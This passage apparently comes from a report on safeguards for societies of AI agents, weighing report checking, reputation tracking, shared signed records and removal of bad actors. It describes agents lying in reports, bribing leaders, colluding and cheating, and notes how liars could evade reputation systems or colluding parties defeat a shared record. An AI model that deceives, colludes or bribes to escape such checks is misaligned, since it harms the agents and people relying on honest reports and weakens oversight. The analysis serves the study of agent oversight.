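Checking reports removes many false accusations, but only if the checker is competent and whoever runs it is honest. A larger model would make fewer mistakes, but Ye and Steinhardt used a very small one because checking every report with a large model would cost too much. Tracking reporters' reputations saves some of that cost because reports from known liars can be ignored. This would work much less well in an open system, where a liar could return under a new name with a fresh reputation of 2/3. Ye and Steinhardt's agents could not rejoin. Their reputation rule also rates only reporters, not the judge.

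Dividing power protects against a dishonest judge. The shared record does this by requiring the other organisations to agree. This gives less protection when several organisations collude. If A and C had both claimed to find a record of a crime by an agent of B, the accusation would have stood under the rule unless B could show that its agent had never signed the entry.

Public records help only if someone or something acts on them. Players in Baltaji and Varshney's game saw the bribes but could not remove the leader. Seyedin and colleagues' agents could vote their manager out but rarely did. In CoordX World, the victims never tried to remove the cheat's agents, and the record protected the victims only because software checked it before allowing an action or upholding a report.

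That works for acts a program can recognise. For deception and collusion, which may come to light only afterwards, *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026) proposes that each agent keep a signed record of its conversations for other agents to inspect. An institution could withdraw an offender's access, and every agent's own software would enforce the withdrawal. The paper describes this infrastructure as necessary but not sufficient. The inspectors would be agents too, and some might take bribes.
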